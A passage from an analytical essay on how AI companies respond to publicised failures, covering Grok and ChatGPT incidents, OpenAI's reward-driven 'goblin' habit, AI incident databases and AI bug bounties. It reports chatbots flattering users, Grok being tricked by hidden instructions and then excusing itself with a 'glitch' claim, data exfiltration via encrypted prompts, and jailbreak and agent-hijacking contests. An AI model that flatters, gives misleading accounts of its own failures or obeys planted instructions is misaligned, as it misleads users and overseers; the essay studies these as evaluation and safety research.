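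xAI promised improvements, but the problem lasted much longer than the 16 hours of July. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still available on the platform. Old images can stay online after a model stops making new ones, so this alone does not prove that the model was unchanged. On 1 December, MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reported a lawsuit in which the state alleges that Grok made sexual images of real children there and that warnings from staff went unheeded.

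These images were shocking, famous and severe, yet the failure did not get a quick and complete fix, so publicity alone does not guarantee one. One possible reason is that xAI had sold Grok as less restricted than its rivals, and a company may be slow to remove a behaviour that is close to what it advertises. Some customers wanted even fewer restrictions. Novak (2026) obtained complaints about Grok that consumers had sent to the US Federal Trade Commission, and the article's title, *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'*, quotes one of them.

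In August 2026, Grok gave its own explanations for two smaller failures. In the first, people tricked it into calling for Musk's assassination and falsely accusing him of viewing child abuse material, partly because it repeated inflammatory text from user profiles. Grok blamed a "prompt-injection glitch", meaning that instructions had been hidden in text it read, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports. Days later, some users got paragraphs of gibberish. Сизов (2026), in *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці*, relays a TechCrunch story in which Grok's account on X called this a rare, temporary glitch. xAI did not answer TechCrunch's questions. Grok's statement is weak evidence that the problem was rare, because a chatbot can produce a plausible excuse without access to the company's logs.

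### A lawsuit and a comparison

A lawsuit can also bring a failure to wide attention. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had given their son details of suicide methods and had at times discouraged him from telling his family. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) traced news reports of OpenAI's response. The company said it was working on easier access to emergency services, ways to reach trusted contacts and stronger protections for teenagers. Separately, it announced that ChatGPT would remind users to take breaks and would help them think through personal problems instead of answering directly. The press presented those changes as a reply to broader criticism, so they cannot be attributed to the lawsuit alone.

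| Case | Speed | Fix | Frequency given | Lasting test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini images, February 2024 | About three weeks after launch | Switched off pictures of people | None | Testing promised before relaunch |
| AI Overviews, May 2024 | Within weeks of launch | More than a dozen technical changes | Policy violations only | None announced |
| ChatGPT sycophancy, April 2025 | Three days after rollout began | Prompt edit, then rollback | None | Sycophancy tests before release |
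| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | 16 hours after the update | Paused replies, removed code, edited prompt | None | None announced |
| ChatGPT and self-harm, August 2025 | Plans announced after the lawsuit | Protections for teenagers and people in crisis | Only in later estimates | None in the news reports traced |
| Grok's undressing images, January 2026 | Explicit images reportedly still online in June | Pledges to improve | None in press accounts | None in press accounts |

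The failures in the first four rows were all publicised, but each also came less than a month after a launch or an update. The company could undo the change, switch the feature off or narrow it, and it had a good idea where to look for the cause. New products also attract journalists and people who enjoy breaking things. Newness could therefore make a failure both more famous and easier to fix, so ease of repair, rather than publicity, may explain part of the companies' speed.

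### Slow jokes and quiet repairs

A failure that built up slowly took longer to fix, even though people found it funny. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that from late 2025 the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. In November users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI started checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch, and "gremlin" by 52%.

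OpenAI did not find this especially alarming. The percentages measure growth, so a 175% rise could mean going from 4 replies in a million to 11. After goblin mentions increased much further with GPT-5.4, another analysis found that a selectable "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions. On average, Nerdy responses therefore had about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses. One of the reward signals used to train that personality had been favouring replies that mentioned creatures, and the habit had spread to replies given without that personality.

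OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so it needed an extra instruction to keep goblins out of OpenAI's coding tool. The process took months and produced new tools for auditing model behaviour. It is an example of how a memorable failure can be useful without setting priorities. One person's anecdote led to a count, and the company decided that the count did not justify treating the problem as an emergency.

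Some users also say that sycophancy persisted after its well-known fix. In TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, they complain that ChatGPT flatters as much as ever, though the reporter's own five tests suggested otherwise. Neither the complaints nor five tests can show how common sycophancy is. Georgetown Law quotes the Stanford researcher Sanmi Koyejo, who thought that fully addressing it would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. The fix was a rollback, which removed the sudden increase in April 2025 but would not have changed any older tendency.

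Companies also fix failures that never become famous. The GDELT Project monitors news around the world and reports biases it finds in language models. According to its *How Evolving Guardrails & RLHF Is Creating False Confidence In LLM Safety*, companies often corrected a bias soon after hearing about it, sometimes within minutes or hours. In the most harmful cases, the group agreed to keep quiet until the company had fixed the bias. A study of only viral failures would miss these fixes.

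However, the repairs were often shallow. Changing a few words in the prompt could bring the same bias back, and routine model updates sometimes undid many fixes at once. The GDELT Project recommends rerunning bias tests every day or week and adding to them over time. It gives no count of reports or fixes, so we know that fast private fixes happen but not how often. By contrast, researchers told xAI in June about a way to make Grok hand over users' chats, and the attack still worked when *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* appeared.

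A company can also act before the public sees anything. In September 2026, safety concerns led OpenAI to drop a model it had planned to launch in October, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

### Responses in 9,705 news reports

A larger collection of cases might depend less on a few scandals. Popchanovska and colleagues took 9,705 entries from three public databases of AI incidents, with one news article per entry. The entries cover many kinds of AI, not only chatbots. A language model extracted any response, by anyone, that the article reported. It found none in 2,803 entries (29%) and sorted 6,893 of the rest into 32 types of response, with up to five types per entry. The table gives the lowest and highest share among the three databases, and its rows overlap because one entry can appear in several.

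| Response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Action by courts, police, regulators or lawmakers | 33.5% to 44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1% to 42.8% |
| Reporting of the incident | 29.2% to 42.1% |
| Restricting the system or its use | 19.5% to 25.2% |
| Compensation or market restrictions | 12.6% to 15.8% |
| Training and support for people | 10.8% to 16.5% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3.3% to 4.4% |

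The restrictions, which include switching off a feature, as Google did with Gemini, appear in only a fifth to a quarter of these entries. Legal action is more common, but outsiders take much of it against companies. The study probably undercounts retraining and internal policy changes because they rarely make the news. It may also undercount denial, since a company that stays silent gives reporters little to write about.

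The labels seem reasonably consistent. Two people independently labelled 300 entries, and their labels overlapped by 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The language model's labels overlapped more with theirs, at 0.76 and 0.81. In a separate check of 375 extracted statements, 86.7% were faithful to the article.

These data still cannot show whether memorable failures get priority. Each entry rests on a single article, generally the first one linked to the incident, so a fix that came a month later would often be missing. Promised fixes count the same as completed ones. Popchanovska and colleagues also did not record how famous each failure was or how often it occurred, and we would need both to test whether more famous failures get fixed first.

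### Would the companies have acted anyway?

The viral cases came to notice because they were public, so it is hard to learn much from how quickly companies fixed them. Suppose a company knows of 1,000 failures, 20 of which go viral, and within a week it fixes 60% of the viral ones and 60% of the rest. That is 12 viral failures and 588 obscure ones. If it fixed only 5% of the obscure ones that quickly, it would still fix 12 viral failures but only 49 others. Newspapers would carry the same 12 stories in both cases, even though the company strongly favours viral failures only in the second.

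Companies have a financial motive to fix viral failures quickly. When Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, made a mistake about a space telescope in a promotional video, shares of Google's parent company fell by up to 9% in a day. Popchanovska and colleagues put the loss in market value at about $100 billion, though the mistake's direct harm to users must have been close to zero. A manager who remembers that day has good commercial reasons to treat the next public embarrassment as urgent, however rare the error behind it is.

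Failures that a company knew about before the public did would be better evidence. If staff had reported a problem months earlier and the company fixed it only after the headlines, publicity probably changed the priority. The sycophancy case partly fits this pattern, because OpenAI's researchers were already working on related problems but the company started adding sycophancy tests to its release process only after the rollback. The rollback is harder to interpret, because OpenAI attributes it to both user feedback and internal signals and does not say whether it would have acted without the public posts.

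Georgetown Law asks for the documents that could settle such questions, including internal reports of sycophancy from before the update and any records of how the company responded. Lawsuits may eventually produce some. If the New Mexico case uncovers dated warnings from xAI's staff, they would show how long the company knew about the images before the scandal and what it did in the meantime.

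## What do AI incident databases count, and what do they miss?

Researchers who study AI incidents mostly use three public databases. These rely mainly on news reports, so an event that no journalist covered is unlikely to appear in them.

### How the databases collect entries

The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers to send in articles. Human editors check each article and group those about the same event. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, by Isaak Mengesha and colleagues, reports that the database had received 5,866 submissions by about May 2026, and that 123 named people had sent 4,932 of them. Most contributors pass on stories they come across, so their reading habits help determine what the database contains. An entry requires only an alleged harm or near harm that involves an AI system. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the latest entry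 at the end of July as number 1618.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, compiles its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* mostly with software. A media-monitoring platform scans 150,000 news sources and groups articles about the same event. Language models then classify the event as an incident, a hazard that could plausibly lead to one, or neither. They also write a summary, label the type of harm and the people affected, and give a reason for the classification.

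The OECD's monitor grew from about 17,629 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026 to about 18,935 by November, an increase of about 1,300 in two months. By comparison, the AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July. But the monitor also counts hazards, in which nothing has gone wrong yet, and these made up 37% of its entries when Mengesha and colleagues counted. One hazard from September is an interview in which Anthropic's chief executive warned that AI agents could take over the internet within a year. The OECD reasonably calls the system a "media discourse monitor".

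The third database is AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies. People review its entries by hand. It defines an incident as a sudden disruption, loss, emergency or crisis that becomes public, according to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025). *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged AIAAIC with the AI Incident Database in September 2026 and removed duplicates, which left 2,872 incidents since 2016.

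Many of these incidents differ from the failures a chatbot developer usually fixes. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies entries in the AI Incident Database, attributes about half of them to systems that generate video, voices or images. It labels 51% of incidents as intentional. In a typical case, a criminal clones the voice of a victim's relative to demand money. The model works as the criminal intended, so the best fix may be a bank's security check.

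The entries vary in severity, and an event can evidently be newsworthy without doing much harm. One rating scheme on the AI Incident Database covers about a hundred incidents and puts 46 of them in the lowest category, "negligible", and only six in the highest.

### Which events get in

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters, which include conditions for entry such as noticing the harm and blaming the AI. Their example is a credit-scoring model that penalises people who live in certain postcodes, in a country where English is not the main language.

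1. **Detection:** someone has to notice that the refusals are unfair.
2. **Attribution:** they have to realise that an AI system is responsible.
3. **Recording:** someone has to make a record, and the record has to survive.
4. **Disclosure:** the record has to reach a person who will report it.
5. **Capture:** the database has to pick up the report.
6. **Scope:** the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

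In this example no applicant can afford to pursue it and no journalist writes about it. The lender eventually replaces the model, and nobody identifies the pattern. A shocking reply from an American chatbot gets into a database much more easily. The user sees it at once, knows that an AI wrote it and posts a screenshot. Then the company issues a statement, which gives reporters a story. Discrimination cases that end up in court fall in between, because they leave good records but it can be hard to show that the AI was at fault.

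The effects of the six filters multiply. Suppose that 90% of shocking replies pass each filter and 50% of unfair credit decisions do. Then 53% (0.9^6) of the shocking replies become entries, compared with 1.6% (0.5^6) of the unfair credit decisions. The unfair credit decisions would have to be 34 times as common to produce the same number of entries. Nobody knows the real percentages, so analysts cannot simply correct the counts.

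AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database also both treat an incident as a single event. Li and colleagues point out that harms without a single trigger, such as a gradual loss of human creativity, are therefore unlikely to appear. The same would be true of a chatbot that gives millions of people slightly bad advice.

Editors' interests also affect what the databases count. Reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo led Atherton to search back through the local press. As a result, 15 of the 148 entries added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The search was still worthwhile because it preserved incidents that the international press had largely ignored.

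### What a count can hide

Each entry also adds one to the total, though the incidents differ greatly in size. One of the 148 covers Discord's automated moderation system, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake. Another covers scammers who tried to cheat a Florida couple with a fake picture of their missing puppy.

The OECD's software, by contrast, can count one event several times. It groups articles that appear within four days of one another, but newspapers often return to a story months later, when a lawsuit begins or a reporter writes about a trend, and those articles can become new entries. The OECD has used its present method only since November 2024 and is still relabelling older entries, which complicates comparisons across that date.

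Even a perfectly consistent database would leave a difficulty, because the number of recorded incidents depends on three things at once:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harms recorded

The number of entries in an incident database could double because people use AI twice as much, because AI does twice as much harm per use, or because journalists report incidents twice as often. These explanations have very different implications for what a company should fix. The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

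To separate these factors, Mengesha and colleagues recommend starting with a precise question with four parts: a subject (who or what is at risk), an opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), a risk event (the harm to count) and a timeframe. It takes the form "Among [subjects] that [have this opportunity], how many [risk events] per [period]?" To answer it, an analyst has to estimate exposure as well as harm. "Are chatbots becoming more dangerous?" does not specify what to count or what to divide the count by.

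The analyst then uses a direct measurement if one is available, an estimate pieced together from partial sources if not, and expert judgement as a last resort. Mengesha and colleagues say the analyst should give no estimate if the plausible range is wider than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree. They reached no classification for cyberattacks or deepfake scams, partly because attackers do not report their failed attempts.

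### Chatbots and self-harm

Their main example is conversations in which US users seek support from AI chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They wanted to know in how many of these conversations each year the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them, and they compared 2024 with 2025.

Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database, and it found two full matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Both 2024 entries were suicides. The 2025 entries were six individual cases, three reports of safety tests and three articles that summarised many events. One summary drew on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking. When the researchers counted instances of harm instead of entries, the total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, almost entirely because of two of the summaries.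 The OECD monitor had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after they removed summaries and duplicates, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

No public source records the number of relevant conversations, so they estimated it in steps:

1. **Users.** ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025. About 18% were in the US, and ChatGPT received between 60% and 75% of web traffic to the main AI services. Scaling up to all chatbots gave 34 million weekly US users at the start and 243 million at the end.
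2. **Relevant conversations.** In October 2025 OpenAI reported that around 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this share to every chatbot and every week. That is about 51,000 people a week at the start and 365,000 at the end, or roughly 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
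3. **Undesired replies.** OpenAI had also published results on how well its models handled difficult conversations about self-harm. From these they inferred that 60% of replies were undesired until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave about 2.4 million conversations with undesired replies in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 relative to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
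| Full matches in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Conversations with undesired replies (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harm per exposure | 60% | 33% | 0.55 times |

The harm per exposure therefore fell to roughly 0.55 of its earlier level. (The paper inverts the division, writing it as 3/1.7, but the answer is about right.) The estimate suggests that each conversation became safer while total harm grew, because use grew faster than the replies improved. Someone who saw only the database entries might conclude that chatbots had become much more dangerous.

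The 0.15% figure has little effect on this conclusion. If the true share were 0.3%, both totals in each year would double, but the rate would still fall from 60% to 33%. The percentages of undesired replies matter much more, and the evidence for them is weaker. OpenAI published some of its results only as graphs or relative changes, and none for models older than GPT-4o. It tested difficult conversations, which probably produce more bad replies than typical ones, so the totals may be too high. Mengesha and colleagues also assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT. That is doubtful for companion apps such as Character.AI, which tend to agree with their users and are popular with teenagers, the group involved in most of the widely reported suicides.

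Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as "Mitigating", meaning that exposure is rising while harm per exposure is falling. To express their uncertainty, they drew many random combinations of estimates, allowing each harm estimate to be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. "Mitigating" received 58.6% of the weight, "Unclassifiable" 31.6%, and "Escalating", in which harm per exposure rises and exposure does not fall, 9.8%. They chose the error margins roughly, so these weights are only a guide. They also varied harm and exposure independently, although they had calculated one from the other, which may exaggerate the uncertainty about harm per exposure.

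*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a broader comparison. It combined entries in the AI Incident Database with lawsuits and with OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and reported content. Between 2023 and 2025, this index of incidents rose to 3.8 times its starting level, while an index of usage rose to 19 times. The ratio of incidents to usage fell to 19.6% of its 2023 value, or to between 11% and 31% when any single source was left out.

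This result is suggestive, but it could partly reflect less thorough reporting. Journalists may lose interest in ordinary failures as AI becomes routine, and Trout and colleagues suspect that growing under-reporting has a large effect on the database counts. If so, the ratio would fall even if AI were no safer. The lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance services and therefore has an interest in AI risks being insurable.

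### Harm to children

Researchers can also use the databases to study harm to a particular group. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents in which someone under 18 plausibly suffered harm or faced a credible risk of it, including 1,143 from the OECD monitor. For each incident, they labelled the harm to the child and the one failure that most directly led to it.

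The largest category of harm, with 475 incidents, concerned children's dignity and how AI systems depicted them. Sexualisation and sexual exploitation accounted for 447 of these, a third of all incidents in the collection. Psychological harms were the next largest category, with 409 incidents, including 79 of compulsive use and 69 of self-harm.

| Main type of failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
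| How people deployed, designed or governed the system | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| Model behaviour or technical fault | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

Jiao and colleagues conclude that model tests are necessary but not enough to anticipate the harms that reports most often document. For example, an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a pupil's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. A better detector would make fewer such mistakes, but even with the same detector, a staff member could have prevented the harm by checking the image before anyone called the police.

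The largest single failure type, with 398 incidents, is the violation of contextual norms, which means using an AI where it breaks expectations about, for example, age or supervision. It includes Snap's chatbot, My AI, which discussed inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues treat this type as a deployment problem rather than a model defect. But Snap could also have asked for a model that behaves differently with children, so the 15% in the table isn't necessarily the limit of what a developer could fix.

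The labels are only moderately reliable. Two people independently labelled a sample of 150 incidents. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they scored 0.73 for types of harm and 0.67 for types of failure, below the usual standard of 0.80 for firm conclusions. They had particular trouble telling violations of contextual norms from breaches of rules, two of the largest failure types. Jiao and colleagues therefore call their findings about failures provisional.

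They also caution that the ranking describes what gets reported. Newspapers can cover fake nude pictures at a school, but a child's growing dependence on a chatbot seldom produces an event to report. A made-up answer was the main failure in only 47 incidents. Children who use chatbots for homework presumably receive false answers far more often than that, but newspapers don't cover errors like a wrong date in an essay.

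### What the databases are good for

Even an incomplete list of incidents gives a minimum. If a database contains three well-documented cases, at least three occurred. But the minimum may be very low, and in the self-harm example it was so far below the estimate that it barely affected the result. It is also only as reliable as the reports behind it, because entries can include unproven allegations.

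The databases also contain stories, which can explain how a harm happened. The school could not have learned from a failure rate that it needed a person to check the detector's alarms. But an outsider can learn only so much from a news article. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that to find the cause of a failure, investigators need activity logs, details of how the developer built the system and sometimes the model's written reasoning. Public databases usually lack all of these. The developer has many of them, so it can learn more from an entry about its own product than anyone else can.

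Entries may be most useful as early warnings. In 2023, pupils at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude pictures of their classmates from ordinary photographs. More than two years later, Grok began undressing people in photographs on X. A company planning an image editor could have learned from the Spanish case alone that it needed to test for such abuse, without knowing how common it was. Drug regulators likewise use voluntary reports as signals to investigate.

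An incident can enter the database years after it happens, which delays the warning. The batch of entries that Atherton describes includes a wrongful arrest from June 2021 that allegedly followed a facial recognition lead. It was added about five years later. New laws in the EU and California require some companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but do not require those reports to be public.

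### Do developers set priorities from them?

The closest evidence comes from companies' disclosures to investors. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues gathered 9,001 incidents from the three databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies, then checked whether each company had disclosed the relevant type of risk. They could compare filings from before and after 1,901 of the incidents.

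| Did the company disclose this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

Incidents rarely changed what companies wrote in their filings. For 1,049 incidents, the filings had not previously mentioned that type of risk, and the next round mentioned it in only 9% of those cases. Where the filings already mentioned the risk, companies usually left the passage unchanged or edited it without adding anything about that risk. Companies reported just 33 of the 1,901 incidents.

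Disclosure also varied with the kind of harm. Filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Alphabet's filings covered the type of risk involved when Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Allmendinger and colleagues think that companies mainly disclose harms that could cost them money. Disclosure has improved, with the share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in filings falling from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

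Language models did most of the labelling, and they agreed closely with a human on a sample of 100 incidents. A more serious limitation is that companies write these filings for investors, so changes to an annual report don't reliably show which failures engineers have fixed. The study also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

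Some companies acted after recorded incidents. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its self-driving cars after an accident in October 2023, and Snap added safeguards to its chatbot, My AI. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute such changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press. The databases recorded these events, but that does not show that anyone at Cruise or Snap consulted them.

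Two other pieces of evidence are weaker. Rao and colleagues, cited by Allmendinger and colleagues, compared recorded incidents with model cards, the documents developers publish about their models, and found that developers paid little attention to fraud and manipulation. Fraud and scams form one of the largest groups in the AI Incident Database, so these developers do not seem to have taken their list of risks from it. Mengesha and colleagues surveyed 44 people who work on AI risk, and 80% said they would use the proposed method themselves. But only one of the 44 came from the technology sector, and people who say they would use a method may not do so.

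None of these studies looked at a developer's internal list of priorities, so they cannot rule out that some teams consult the databases. A team that ranked its fixes by the number of entries would largely be ranking them by news coverage, and the figures could make that ranking seem more objective than it is. It would learn more by searching its own logs for conversations similar to those in the entries, including ones journalists never heard about.

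## What do bug bounties pay for?

Companies publish the rules and prices for their bug bounties, so anyone can see which failures they will pay outsiders to report. The main AI programmes mostly pay nothing for the offensive or ridiculous replies that people post as screenshots, although we might expect them to pay well for these if companies cared most about memorable failures.

### How a bounty works

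The company publishes a scope, which lists the products and the kinds of failure it will pay for. A researcher who finds a failure within the scope sends a report with proof, usually steps that the company's staff can repeat. The staff check the report and judge how severe the failure is, which largely determines the award. The failure also has to be new to them. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered the company's AI products until October 2025, offered nothing for issues that Google already knew about.

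Under these rules, Google rated the impact and the probability of each attack and set the award from a grid:

| | High impact | Medium impact | Low impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High probability | Up to $13,337 | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 |
| Medium probability | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 | $100 to $500 |
| Low probability | $1,337 | $100 to $500 | Hall-of-fame credit |

In the grid, "probability" meant how easily someone could carry out the attack (for example, whether they first needed the victim's device) and how likely the victim was to notice, so Google could give a high rating to an attack that nobody had ever used. The grid otherwise resembles the formula for expected harm. Its impact rating included the number of users at risk, so a flaw in a popular product could earn more than the same flaw in an obscure one.

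A panel chose the final amount and could pay more for "unusually clever or severe" flaws. Only severity affects expected harm, so rewarding cleverness gave striking failures a small advantage.

### One payment per failure

Suppose two flaws fall in the same cell of the grid and earn $1,337 each, but users have run into one 100 times and the other 10 million times. If a thousand more researchers report the common flaw the next day, Google pays them nothing. An outsider who saw only the two payments could not tell which flaw was common.

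A very common failure may earn no award, because staff or complaining customers will often notice it before a researcher does. The failures that earn awards are therefore probably rarer, on average, than those a company learns about in other ways.

Some programmes pay only the first team to succeed. OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty* offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that made the ChatGPT agent answer all ten of the programme's questions about biological and chemical dangers, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* offered the same prizes. A second team with an equally good jailbreak could not win the top prize, even if its discovery showed that such jailbreaks were easy to find.

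By counting duplicate reports, a company could learn which flaws are easier to find, which the payments don't show. If 1,000 researchers examine a product, and each has a 5% chance of finding one flaw and a 0.1% chance of finding another, on average 50 will find the first and one will find the second. The company still wouldn't know how prevalent either flaw is, and researchers who expect no payment for a known flaw have little reason to report it.

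### The current programmes

Several of the programmes below pay for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) defines these as vulnerabilities that consistently bypass its model's safety measures across many topics. Other programmes cover agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as browsing the web or sending an email.

| Programme | Pays for | Top award | Paid so far | Does frequency or reproducibility matter? |
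|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI programme | Attacks that alter a victim's account, leak data or steal a model | $20,000, or $30,000 with multipliers | Over $430,000 for AI issues by October 2025 | Flagship products pay more; reporters must verify the flaw |
| OpenAI security bounty | Software vulnerabilities | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | 417 awards by spring 2026 | Extra for high-quality reports |
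| OpenAI safety bounty | Hijacked agents and other causes of material harm | $7,500 | Six awards by about mid-2026 | Hijacks must work at least half the time |
| OpenAI biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | No total announced | Must defeat a set biosafety challenge |
| Anthropic jailbreak bounty | Universal jailbreaks | $35,000 | $55,000 in one 2025 challenge | Must work across a set of questions |
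| Gray Swan contest | Hijacking agents with hidden instructions | $300,000 shared among winners | Prizes offered in October 2026 | Attacks take place in simulated environments |

None of these published terms ties an award to how many people have encountered the failure. Google's terms come closest. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, an attack that alters a victim's data earns up to $20,000 in a flagship product such as Search and up to $15,000 in a standard one such as the coding tool Jules. The flagship products presumably have more users, so the higher limit crudely accounts for how many people are exposed. Multipliers can add another $10,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, and TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* says they reward the quality and novelty of a report.

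Microsoft has also extended its bounties to AI, as Quinn, in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, notes.

Top awards attract attention but are a poor guide to typical ones. In spring 2026, OpenAI's security bounty had a maximum of $100,000, but its average payout over the previous three months was $590.95, according to Quinn. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the company raised its awards in November and that the midpoints of its ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. Even after the increase, a critical flaw in a core product would normally earn at most $30,000, with larger sums reserved for exceptional cases.

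Awards for universal jailbreaks have also risen. Anthropic's *Model safety bug bounty* offered up to $15,000 in 2024, and the company's top award was $25,000 in May 2025 and $35,000 by 2026. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled its award from $25,000 to $50,000. The companies may now consider jailbreaks more dangerous because their models know more about biology. Jailbreaks may also have become harder to find. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), Matt Fredrikson, who runs the company, says that AI companies have made their models much more robust and that fewer people are now able and willing to attack them. Researchers will want more money for a discovery that takes more work, so an award can rise while the failure gets rarer.

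Unlike ordinary bounties, Gray Swan's contests measure how long determined attackers take to break a model. In its first competition, in 2024, contestants broke some Chinese open models within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, though clever contestants could usually break them within about a day. These times help to compare the models' defences, but not how often the models fail in ordinary use.

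The 2026 contest, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, asks competitors to hide instructions in web pages or forum posts that an agent will read. An ordinary user could be attacked this way without doing anything unusual, so the contest is closer to everyday use than one in which people coax a chatbot into saying something forbidden. But the hostile pages are made for the contest. To estimate how common the problem is, a company would need to know how often its agents encounter such pages on the real web.

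### Why Google doesn't pay for bad answers

Google asks people to report jailbreaks, false statements and other content failures through each product's feedback function. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) explains that this function records details, such as the user's context and the model version, that Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour. The teams can then correct it with further training of the whole model. OpenAI made a similar argument when it launched its first bounty in 2023, saying that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (TechRadar, *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*).

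This seems right for most bad answers. A security flaw is often a mistake in a particular piece of code, which an engineer can correct and then test against the original attack. A model's tendency to make up references doesn't come from a particular piece of code, and blocking one made-up reference leaves the tendency in place. Similarly, the GDELT Project found that rewording a prompt could bring back a bias that a company had corrected.

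If 10,000 people submit feedback about the same kind of false answer, the company has 10,000 reports, whereas a bounty would pay for one and discourage the rest. Feedback is therefore a better guide to prevalence than bounty payments. It is still a poor guide, because people can't flag a falsehood they believe.

Paying for bad answers could also be very expensive. In the invented example from the first section, failure B occurred 500,000 times. If B were the habit of making up references, the company would have to decide whether to count it as one failure or 500,000. At $100 each, 500,000 failures would cost $50 million. Bounty programmes for ordinary software already struggle with the volume of reports. The software platform GitHub split its programme into a public and a private scheme after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood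 of AI-generated reports*).

### The case for paying for universal jailbreaks

Google's argument is weaker for universal jailbreaks. One such jailbreak can unlock answers to many dangerous questions, and finding it takes far more effort than noticing a false answer. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a bounty in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, about 16 hours each, trying to get a filtered model to answer ten forbidden questions. Few people would spend that long just to report a jailbreak through a feedback button, and someone who wants to use one to build a weapon won't report it.

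A jailbreak of this kind can also have a discrete fix. Anthropic's bounties test its filters, which the company can update after a successful attack without retraining the model. It ran its 2024 and May 2025 programmes on safeguards it had not yet released, so it could repair them before any user depended on them.

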